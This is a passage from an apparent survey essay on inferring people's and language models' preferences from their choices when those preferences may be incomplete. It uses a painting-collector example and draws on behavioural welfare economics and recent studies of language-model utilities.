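The problem gets worse when the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the behaviour perfectly can't determine the reward function from it alone, because for every reward function, some planner yields exactly that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

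It is tempting to answer that the observer should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they point to three explanations that are always available:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Does what the agent does, whatever the reward |
| One for each action the agent takes, zero for every other action | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
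| Minus one for each action the agent takes, zero for every other action | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each explanation in the table adds only a line or two to such a description, which makes it among the simplest possible, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little length. Saying that someone wants to be ill and is very bad at becoming ill is about as simple as saying that they want to be healthy and pursue health imperfectly.

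Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results, but they only argue for the last step, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the three in the table. Such an account would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about that. The argument is plausible, and even without it the reversed explanation remains a problem. An observer who can't rule out any reward function can't act safely, because whatever the observer does, some possible reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

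They conclude that observation alone isn't enough, and that the observer also needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as nearly rational behaviour. They treat revealed preference theory as one such assumption, often acceptable but easy to take too far, because people who fail to get something may still have wanted it. The explanation of the collector in the second row of the table attaches a separate value to every swap, much as the economist split the options until no choice could violate the axioms.

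Incompleteness adds a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent has a reward function and ask whether an observer can find it. A full reward function ranks every pair of actions in a given situation, and the collector may not have one. An observer who knew that the collector follows status quo maintenance could work out that the collector judges z better than w and doesn't rank x against either. That would separate the collector's goals from the collector's planning, but there would still be no full ranking to recover.

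### Building the biases into the model

An early attempt to supply the missing assumptions modelled people's mistakes explicitly. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) imagined people walking through a town to find somewhere to eat. Their program compared many possible walkers, who differed in their utilities, their beliefs about which places were open, how random their choices were, and how strongly they preferred immediate rewards. It then calculated which walkers best explained the observed routes.

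Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Her route makes sense if she prefers the cafe but gives in to temptation when she is near the donut shop. In another example, a walker chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and a program that allowed for temptation still gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the visit to the cafe as noise. In experiments, people also tended to explain the routes by temptation.

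This is an improvement for anyone whose problem is temptation or a false belief. But the program models every walker as having a complete utility function, so it can't infer that a walker lacks one.

The same approach could account for the collector's refusals by adding a bonus for keeping what one owns, so that the collector swaps only if the new painting is better by more than the bonus. The collector gives up w for z, so z is better than w by more than the bonus. The collector won't give up x for z, so z is better than x by no more than the bonus, which means x is better than w. The collector won't give up w for x either, so x is better than w by no more than the bonus, which means z is better than x. The model therefore ranks z first, x second and w third, no matter how often the collector owned each painting.

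That accounts for who held what, but not for the missing judgement. The loss-averse owner, who counts losses three times and weights beauty and history equally, gives the same six answers as the collector. For that owner, x and w are tied once the loss aversion is removed. Two models of bias therefore fit the choices perfectly but give different answers about whether x is better than w, and neither can show that x and w are unranked, as they are for the collector.

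An observer can sometimes learn the preferences even of a biased agent. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies choices with two options, such as a doctor's decision whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If needless treatment carries a loss of c and a missed heart attack a loss of 1 − c, the best rule is to treat when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. An observer can therefore find c from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. When tests always settle the diagnosis, every value of c fits the decisions, so uncertainty makes c easier to learn. Under certain conditions, the observer can find the exact value of c even when the doctor ignores some of the evidence.

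The method still assumes that the doctor has one value of c. Suppose a doctor considers both 0.1 and 0.3 reasonable and follows the hospital's default unless both values favour departing from it. The default has the same role here as the painting on the collector's wall. If the default is to treat, the doctor treats every patient with a probability of at least 10%, and the observer concludes that c is 0.1. If the default is to send patients home, the same doctor treats only those with a probability of at least 30%, and the observer concludes that c is 0.3.

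### Agents who are still learning

People may also choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone using a film recommendation system who tries several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. In their analysis, what an observer can learn from the user's choices alone depends on how the user learns.

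Their first type of learner has vanishing regret: over time, the average loss from not always choosing the best option falls to zero. When the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, the observer can guess that the learner's last choice was the best one. The observer's total loss from acting on that guess is at most one unit more than the bound on the learner's total loss. But no method can guarantee to recover the full reward function. If someone watches only thrillers, for example, the observer can infer their favourite genre but not whether they like comedies almost as much. For every method, there is a learner of this type for whom the error grows in proportion to the number of choices.

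The second type keeps making noisy Bradley-Terry choices while its estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer can recover the rewards, apart from an arbitrary constant, by finding the values that would produce the observed frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the errors, ignoring that constant, shrink over time, though they leave some related guarantees as conjectures. The noise is useful because it shows how much lower the rewards of the less popular options are.

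That is also why the noise model matters. In the collector's case, the observer treats ownership as noise and converts it into strength of preference. The results on learners also assume a true reward for the learner to discover. A collector who gradually builds up precedents would look like someone learning their own tastes, but the resulting ranking depends on arbitrary first choices, so the collector has not discovered it.

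### Language models as the observed agents

Researchers now apply these methods to language models as well as people. In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, presented each pair in both orders, and combined the answers.

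They then fitted a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models became larger. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

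The evidence is stronger for transitivity than for completeness. Because the models had to choose, Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness. But an agent with complete preferences is indecisive if it finds many options exactly equal, and an agent that follows precedent can be perfectly decisive about options it never judged. The low rate of cycles is more informative. If an observer drew one choice at random from each of the collector's pairs, with x owned half the time, the three choices would form a cycle 25% of the time, the same rate as if each were decided by a coin toss. A rate below 1% means that groups of three like the collector's are rare, or that something determines the choices consistently where preferences are missing.

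Mazeika and colleagues found comparisons in which the answer depended on the order of the options. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and again when the two were swapped. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" as expressing indifference when forced to choose, and they support this by showing that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better.

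A missing preference would produce the same pattern. An agent that takes the first option unless the second is better would pick "A" over a whole range of amounts, just as the collector keeps the current painting. A true tie would occur at only one amount, and it would be a coincidence if that amount were exactly $3,000. The example includes only three amounts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have switched at $3,100. The better fit doesn't settle the question either. Averaging turns both ties and missing preferences into rates of 50%, which is how the first fit to the collector treated x. This protects the scores from a bias towards one letter, but it discards the evidence that could distinguish a missing preference from a tie.

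The fitted utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long passages of computer code. The researchers could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activity using a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of that activity. These results make it unlikely that the answers are arbitrary, but the utilities could still be a product of the fit. A successful probe shows that the information needed to construct a ranking is present, but not that the agent has combined it into one. For example, someone who could read the collector's separate impressions of beauty and history could predict the scores from the first fit by adding those impressions with weights of 1.4 and 1.

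The difference matters for the study's most widely discussed results, the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. An agent with conflicting ways of weighing outcomes has a range of acceptable rates, like the collector's range from 1/3 to 3, and a single fitted number does not show how wide that range is.

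### What happens when models may decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models two additional answer options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". They first asked the models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. Mahajan and colleagues argue that forced choice often imposes a decisive preference where the model may have none.

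They also compared these abstract rankings with rankings from the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. The two often disagreed when the models had to choose in both settings. They agreed much more when the models could answer the abstract questions neutrally and those neutral answers were left out. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that forcing the abstract comparisons had added answers that reflected little preference, much as forced choice seems to do with people.

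When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models chose neutral answers so often that few decisive choices were left to rank, so the drop doesn't mean their values were inconsistent. The neutral answers are also hard to interpret. "Depends" may mean that a question leaves out important facts, which is different from being unable to rank two values when every fact is known. "Equal Preference" could mean a tie or no ranking between the two values, and Mahajan and colleagues didn't test whether a small improvement to one option would change the answer.

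Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found more consistency when they asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with different returns and risks. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and every model was averse to risk. However, moving a portfolio to a different position on the menu or adding a clearly worse third portfolio could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These changes reversed the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

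Their measure of completeness is the probability that a model's reply is one of the options on the menu. A model that tossed a fair coin between "A" and "B" would get a perfect score, so the measure shows whether the model answers the question, not whether it can rank the options. The collector would also pass their test of transitivity in both of the cases fitted above. With x owned half the time, two of the three pairs show no majority, so the test doesn't apply. With x owned 90% of the time, the majorities rank x over z over w without a cycle. A model can therefore do well on both measures and still have gaps in its ranking, though gaps are probably less likely when the options are described by two numbers, for risk and return, than when the questions are about lives or values.

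### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues challenge the assumption that each model has one ranking plus noise. They asked seven models with publicly available weights to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, US city populations, and isotope half-lives. They tested a condition that the Bradley-Terry model and related statistical models must meet. If i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i must beat k at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. The collector breaks this condition, because x beats z half the time and z always beats w, but x beats w only half the time.

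The models broke it too in nearly every combination of model and task, by more than chance could explain. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked only at answers to the same wording with the options in the same order, so a preference for the letter "A" can't account for all of them.

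They then fitted a mixture in which the model picks one of several rankings at random before each choice and follows it with some noise. The mixture predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and did best on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. For the moral dilemmas, it needed the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe the choices of DeepSeek-R1 14B, but only one for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Some models also required several rankings for city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and forty-first in another. The need for several rankings can therefore reflect confusion about facts as well as conflicting values.

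A mixture of two rankings would fit the collector perfectly in both of the earlier cases. The weighting that favours beauty ranks x over z over w, and the one that favours history ranks z over w over x. Following each ranking half the time gives the observed rates of 50%, 50% and 100%, and following the beauty ranking 90% of the time gives 90%, 90% and 100%. The fitted rankings would then be those of the collector's own two weightings, which is much better than a single ranking the collector never held. But the proportions, 50% or 90%, would still measure only how often the collector owned x.

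The mixture also describes an agent that adopts a complete ranking before every choice, which the collector never does. Chawla and colleagues say only that language models behave as if they had several rankings, and they make no claim about the mechanism. They also note that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related comparisons together. Their results are strong evidence against the assumption of a single noisy ranking, but they don't show whether a model switches between complete rankings or has an incomplete one that some other feature of the question fills in.

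## Inferring a partial ranking and acting on it

An observer can learn from the collector's choices without assuming a full ranking. The collector always chooses z over w, but when x is offered against either of those paintings, the collector sometimes chooses x and sometimes the other painting. The simplest way to use this record is to keep only the comparisons that no choice contradicts.

### Comparisons that no choice contradicts

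Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the menu or ancillary conditions. "Ancillary condition" is their term for a circumstance that may affect a choice but doesn't matter for judging how well off the person is, such as the order of the options or which one is the status quo. They think choices deserve respect simply as choices, so they don't try to work out what the person was aiming at.

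The resulting ranking can't contain a cycle if the record includes every finite menu, because the person could then choose nothing from a menu of the options in the cycle. The ranking may still not be transitive. If someone chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}, the ranking puts a above b and b above c, but a and c are unranked because each was chosen once when the other was available.

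Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can make more comparisons without overruling a choice. Ranking a above b, when the person once chose b with a available, would mean treating that choice as a mistake.

How well this works for the collector depends on which choices the observer sees:

| Choices on record | Ranking under the rule |
|---|---|
| Every menu, with each painting owned in turn | z above w, and x unranked |
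| The same, but the collector owns x whenever x is available | x, then z, then w |
| The same as the first row, without the choices made while owning x | z, then w, then x |
| A collector who set a precedent for x over z, on every menu | x, then z, then w |

Only the first ranking matches the collector's judgements. In the second row, the collector always keeps x, so no choice contradicts the claim that x is best. The third row shows what can happen when an economist discards choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, for instance when the person choosing was confused, but want economists to state their reasons. An economist who thought owners of x were too attached to it might drop their choices, and would then conclude that x is the worst of the three.

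A new circumstance can remove a comparison but never add one, so a short record can err only by producing too many comparisons. As long as the collector never takes a painting while a better one is available, the rule captures all of the collector's judgements of "better", and possibly some the collector doesn't hold. An observer can therefore trust the rule more when it leaves two paintings unranked than when it ranks one above the other.

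Mistakes have the opposite effect. If the collector has a 1% chance of absent-mindedly taking w over z each time, a record of a hundred choices between w and z has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a single mistake removes the only correct comparison.

The rule also depends on separating ancillary conditions from features of the options, since distinguishing options too finely would leave no choices to compare. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A planner who has to give a person a red or a green car can ask which colour that person would choose, because the colour stays the same whoever chooses. The date on which the person chooses is an ancillary condition, because it concerns the act of choosing.

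This test is less clear for ownership. If a buyer swaps paintings on behalf of the loss-averse owner, that owner still feels the loss. For the collector, ownership only affects how to settle a choice between unranked paintings. An observer therefore has to know whether the client is the loss-averse owner or the collector before deciding whether ownership is ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may disagree about which conditions are ancillary, and say that their method can at least show the source of a disagreement.

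### Modelling how the choices arise

In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) think economists can make finer comparisons by explaining why choices vary. They assume that a person has one complete ranking and that irrelevant details distort it. The observer proposes a kind of distortion, then looks for rankings that could have produced all the observed behaviour under that distortion. If no ranking could have, the observer rejects the proposed distortion.

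In one of their examples, a person always sees the options a, b and c in alphabetical order. On Mondays her choices fit the ranking c, a, b, and on Fridays they fit a, c, b. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves a and c unranked. But suppose she takes the first option that is good enough, or the best available if none is. On Mondays she passes over a to reach c, so a isn't good enough that day and c must be better. On Fridays she is less demanding and stops at a. The only ranking consistent with both days is c, a, b.

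The two methods can even give opposite answers. For example, someone might rank four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. Option b comes above a both times, which suggests that b is better. But Rubinstein and Salant assume that anyone who reverses two options also reverses the order of everything between them. Only two underlying rankings could then lead to both reports (c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c), and both put a above b.

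That conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about mistakes, and the assumption's fit with two reports is weak evidence for it. Still, the example illustrates how people can make the same mistake in every circumstance an observer happens to see.

Assuming a complete ranking can lead the observer to attribute to the collector a judgement the collector has not made. If the observer proposes that owning a painting moves it up the owner's ranking, the method puts z above x, as the model with a bonus for keeping what one owns did.

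Modelling the process doesn't require a complete ranking, though. Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, considers an agent who maintains the status quo. If this agent keeps x when offered z, we learn only that the agent doesn't prefer z. An observer who used this model and only ever saw the collector owning x would correctly conclude that neither of the other paintings is better than x, but would not rank x first.

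No such model helps with the collector who follows precedent, because every later choice looks like a judgement. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* reviews two proposals about which choices to treat as evidence of welfare. One is to trust choices that stay the same across contexts, and this collector's choice of x over z would qualify. The other is to trust choices made after rational deliberation, which requires finding out how each choice came about. If the collector's reason for taking x is "I took it last time", the observer learns that the choice does not reflect a judgement.

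### A set of utility functions

A single utility function can't represent a ranking with gaps, but a set of functions can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, study rankings of lotteries, which give prizes with known probabilities. Their representation uses a set U of utility functions:

p ≽ q if and only if Eₚ(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where Eₚ(u) is the average utility of lottery p according to u. They prove that a transitive ranking has such a representation exactly when it meets two conditions, for any finite set of prizes and many infinite ones. Under independence, if p is at least as good as q, then mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions doesn't change this. Under continuity, the ranking carries over to the limits of sequences of lotteries. Both conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility, with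 continuity slightly strengthened, so the only axiom they give up is completeness.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern anticipated this idea in 1944, when they suggested that doing without completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't work it out. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that keeps a single function, which only has to agree with the comparisons the agent does make. For the collector, the average of the two weightings, 2a + 2b, is such a function, since it puts z above w. But it also puts z above x, which is not one of the collector's judgements, and the function doesn't distinguish the two cases. As Dubra and colleagues point out, one can't recover the original ranking from a function of this kind.

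The collector's judgements only partly determine the set of weightings. Adding this average to the collector's two weightings changes no comparison, because whenever those two rank a pair of options the same way, the average does too. We can therefore infer the extremes of the set from the judgements, in this case the ratios of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, but not how many weightings the collector has in mind.

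Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, applies the same idea to beliefs. His agents have a set of probabilities for each uncertain event, and prefer one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. Suppose one person puts the chance that a painting is genuine between 50% and 80%, another puts it between 30% and 60%, and a ticket pays a dollar if the painting is genuine. The first person will buy the ticket only for less than 50 cents, and the second will sell it only for more than 60 cents, so they don't bet. If they instead put the chance at exactly 65% and 45%, any price between 45 and 65 cents would suit both. Bewley thinks this helps to explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other.

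All these representations assume transitive judgements. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices that violate both completeness and transitivity, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model of choice under uncertainty that relaxes both at once. For people who choose this way, a set of utilities would still only approximate their preferences, though better than a single utility would.

### Learning the set from choices

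One recent method learns two utility functions from menus on which people can keep more than one option. In an example from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), each option is a number, and the chooser's two utilities are hidden from the learner:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.88 |
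| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

From {2.8, 6.8} the chooser keeps only 6.8, which is higher on both utilities. From {5.2, 6.8} the chooser keeps both, because each is higher on one utility. For each utility, the learner starts with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, and updates it to fit the choices. After 100 choices among 60 options, it has an estimate of both curves, with a margin of error at every point.

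For the collector, this method needs choices like keeping both x and z from {x, z}. If the collector could keep only one, and kept x, the learner would conclude that x is better on both utilities. The method also assumes the number of utilities, which is two in this example. Finding two objectives doesn't establish that there is a gap. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) stresses, incommensurability is a relation between options, not objectives. Someone who always weighted beauty and history equally would have two objectives but no gaps in their ranking.

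Cailloux and Destercke review methods from decision analysis that treat gaps in two ways. Robust methods start with every ranking the person might have, rule out those that conflict with what the person has said, and draw only the conclusions that hold in all the remaining rankings. Suppose someone prefers an option rated (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one rated (0, 4, 0), and equal ratings on a criterion never affect a comparison. Then they must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but nothing follows about how they rank (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2). This gap is in the observer's knowledge, and another question might close it.

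Outranking methods can leave two options unranked even when the observer knows every rating and the rule for comparing them. In one simplified version, an option ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria and isn't worse by 2 or more on any. If two options are rated (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), neither ranks at least as high as the other, because the first does as well on only one criterion and the second is worse by 2 on the third.

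Letting people say they can't compare two options is a direct way to find gaps of the second kind. Cailloux and Destercke cite a 2012 study by Deparis and colleagues that did this. An assistant that stores such answers also has to reason with them correctly. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on partial rankings of 100 items. In some questions, a chain of comparisons settled which of two items ranked higher. Among questions with a definite answer, these were the only type for which the researchers saw a model wrongly reply that there was none. An assistant that made this mistake would treat a settled preference as a gap.

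### Choosing for someone with gaps

Suppose the collector goes abroad and leaves a buyer in charge who knows both weightings. Four rules suggest themselves:

| Rule | Collector owns w, dealer offers z | Collector owns x, dealer offers z | Collector owns neither and the buyer must take x or z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only if both weightings agree | Swap | Keep x | No answer |
| Ask about unranked pairs | Swap | Depends on the reply | Depends on the reply |
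| Keep the default unless something is better | Swap | Keep x | Take whichever is the default |
| Choose the best worst case | Swap | Swap | Take z |

All four rules give the collector z in place of w. Acting only on agreement is the most cautious rule and never leaves the collector with something worse than before. But if the buyer applies it one swap at a time, it can miss a series of swaps that both weightings favour, so the buyer should apply it to whole plans where possible.

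Whether asking helps depends on whether the gap is in the buyer's knowledge or in the collector's preferences. Suppose the collector has a definite weighting, and the buyer thinks 3a + b and a + 3b are equally likely. Without asking, the buyer should take z, which scores 20 either way, while x scores 22 or 10. After asking, the buyer can take x in the first case and z in the second, for an average of 21. If a coin is worth one point, the question is worth up to one coin. If the collector has no definite weighting, the honest reply is "I can't say", and the buyer gains nothing by spending a coin on the question. Pressing for an answer would only make the collector set a precedent. The collector may still want to set it personally, which is a reason to ask when the question costs little.

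Keeping the default settles more cases, and Bewley defends a similar rule, which he calls inertia. He describes it as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. The weakness of keeping the default is that whoever sets it decides the outcome whenever the ranking doesn't compare the options. If a dealer delivers x "on approval", a buyer who treats x as the default and can't rank it against the alternatives will keep it because the dealer sent it.

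Choosing the option with the best worst case always gives an answer, but it can override the collector. The buyer would exchange x for z because x's lowest score is 10 and z's is 20, although the collector would have refused. The rule seems more reasonable in the last column, where there is no default and either choice is acceptable. Even then, the buyer shouldn't record the result as a preference for z.

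A buyer who makes many purchases should also remember how earlier choices settled such gaps, to avoid losses like those with the prints.

### Why so many policies count as efficient

The cautious rule is more restrictive when a government chooses for many people at once. Economists call a situation efficient if no change would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The more gaps people have in their rankings, the harder it is to find such a change. The government planner may have gaps too. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), the planner and every individual each have a set of utility functions and reserve judgement when those functions conflict.

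For example, a town of 1,000 people is deciding how large its park should be. Each hectare costs $6,000, or $6 per resident. When the park has s hectares, each resident would pay up to 12 − s dollars per hectare for a little more land, but would want three times as much to give some up. Adding land is an improvement if 12 − s is more than 6, which means the park is smaller than 6 hectares. Selling land is an improvement only if 3(12 − s) is less than 6, which means the park is larger than 10 hectares. Every size from 6 to 10 hectares is therefore efficient. If residents wanted only 12 − s dollars per hectare to give up land, only 6 hectares would be efficient.

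Mandler (2025) writes in *The Trouble with Welfare Economics* that cost-benefit analysts avoid this problem by using only people's smallest valuations. In this town they would recommend 6 hectares, the smallest efficient park. Mandler objects that the practice is biased against public goods.

The problem also affects ordinary trade. Suppose one person would sell an apple for at least three oranges and buy one for at most a third of an orange, while another would sell for at least two oranges and buy for at most half of one. No exchange of apples for oranges benefits them both. If a few apples changed hands by accident, the two people's valuations would shift slightly, but probably not enough to create a trade that both wanted, so the new allocation would also be efficient. In his 2008 paper, Mandler shows that when people have ranges of valuations, almost every efficient allocation is surrounded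 by others. A slight distortion, such as a little pollution, then usually calls for no response.

How much this matters depends on the width of the ranges. If the town's residents wanted only 10% more to give up land than they would pay for it, the efficient sizes would run from 6 to about 6.5 hectares, and few councils would mind. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion approaches the standard one as inconsistencies in choice become small. But if people's valuations barely change with how much they have, even a narrow range can cover many allocations.

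Some of the range may also come from mistakes. Mandler's 2008 paper applies a version of Bernheim and Rangel's rule to choices that vary for any reason, including exposure to an irrelevant number. If economists could identify such effects with a model like Rubinstein and Salant's, they could remove them and keep only the range that reflects real gaps.

### Protecting old trades

Mandler has proposed two solutions. In the earlier one, from *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2016), a planner adds up people's utilities separately for each group of goods, such as health care or schooling. If the benefit from one group doesn't depend on the others, and extra amounts bring less and less benefit, a single allocation is best, even though individuals can't weigh one group against another. But the planner has to judge who gains most from an extra unit of a good, which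 is difficult whether or not preferences are complete.

Mandler's later proposal, in *Welfare and Policymaking* (2025), needs no utilities. A policy change must pass an "availability test", which requires that people can still afford whatever they bought before. Suppose a household buys ten loaves of bread at $2 each and ten pints of milk at $1 each, for $30 in total. A reform lowers the price of bread to $1 and raises the price of milk to $3, so the same basket costs $40. The reform passes if the household receives another $10. The household can then repeat its old purchases or buy something else, and the government needs to know only prices and past purchases.

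One way to pass the test is to give people a right to repeat their old transactions. A city that ended rent control, for example, could let existing tenants keep renting at the old price. A second way is to hold prices steady for consumers while firms face prices that reward efficient production. Mandler suggests this for deregulating a public utility and for opening a country to trade. He argues in the *Introduction* that governments can protect people from harm from new technology in this way without slowing growth.

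The same idea solves the workshop's problem if the lost picture was a print. The workshop can supply another copy of x without finding out whether the customer was loss-averse or unable to rank x against z.

Mandler's claim that nobody can legitimately object to a change that passes the test seems too strong. Someone who never got a rent-controlled flat has no old transaction to repeat, and may reasonably object to a reform that protects only those who did. People also care about things they don't buy, such as clean air. And many reforms may pass the test, which gives no way to choose among them. When a government can't tell what people prefer, it most needs a safeguard against harm, and the test works better as that than as a measure of what is best.

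### Replacing preferences as the target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that developers of AI systems should stop aiming to satisfy preferences, partly because a utility function leaves out the possibility that some values are incommensurable. They also argue that preferences don't capture the content of values. A ranking can show that someone prefers one act to another without showing that the second would be cruel or unfair, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

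A set of utility functions answers only the first objection, by leaving incommensurable options unranked. A record of the collector's swaps shows that z is better than w, but not that beauty and historical interest are what matter. The record would look the same if the collector had bought the paintings to spite a rival.

But a partial ranking is still evidence of what people value, and most roles require such evidence. A buyer who refused to swap w for z would be failing the collector, even if the buyer followed every other standard of the trade. Where the collector has not judged between two options, the ranking doesn't determine whether the buyer should ask, keep the default or choose the safer option. That depends on what a buyer owes a client, and a negotiated standard could settle it without assuming that the collector prefers x or z.
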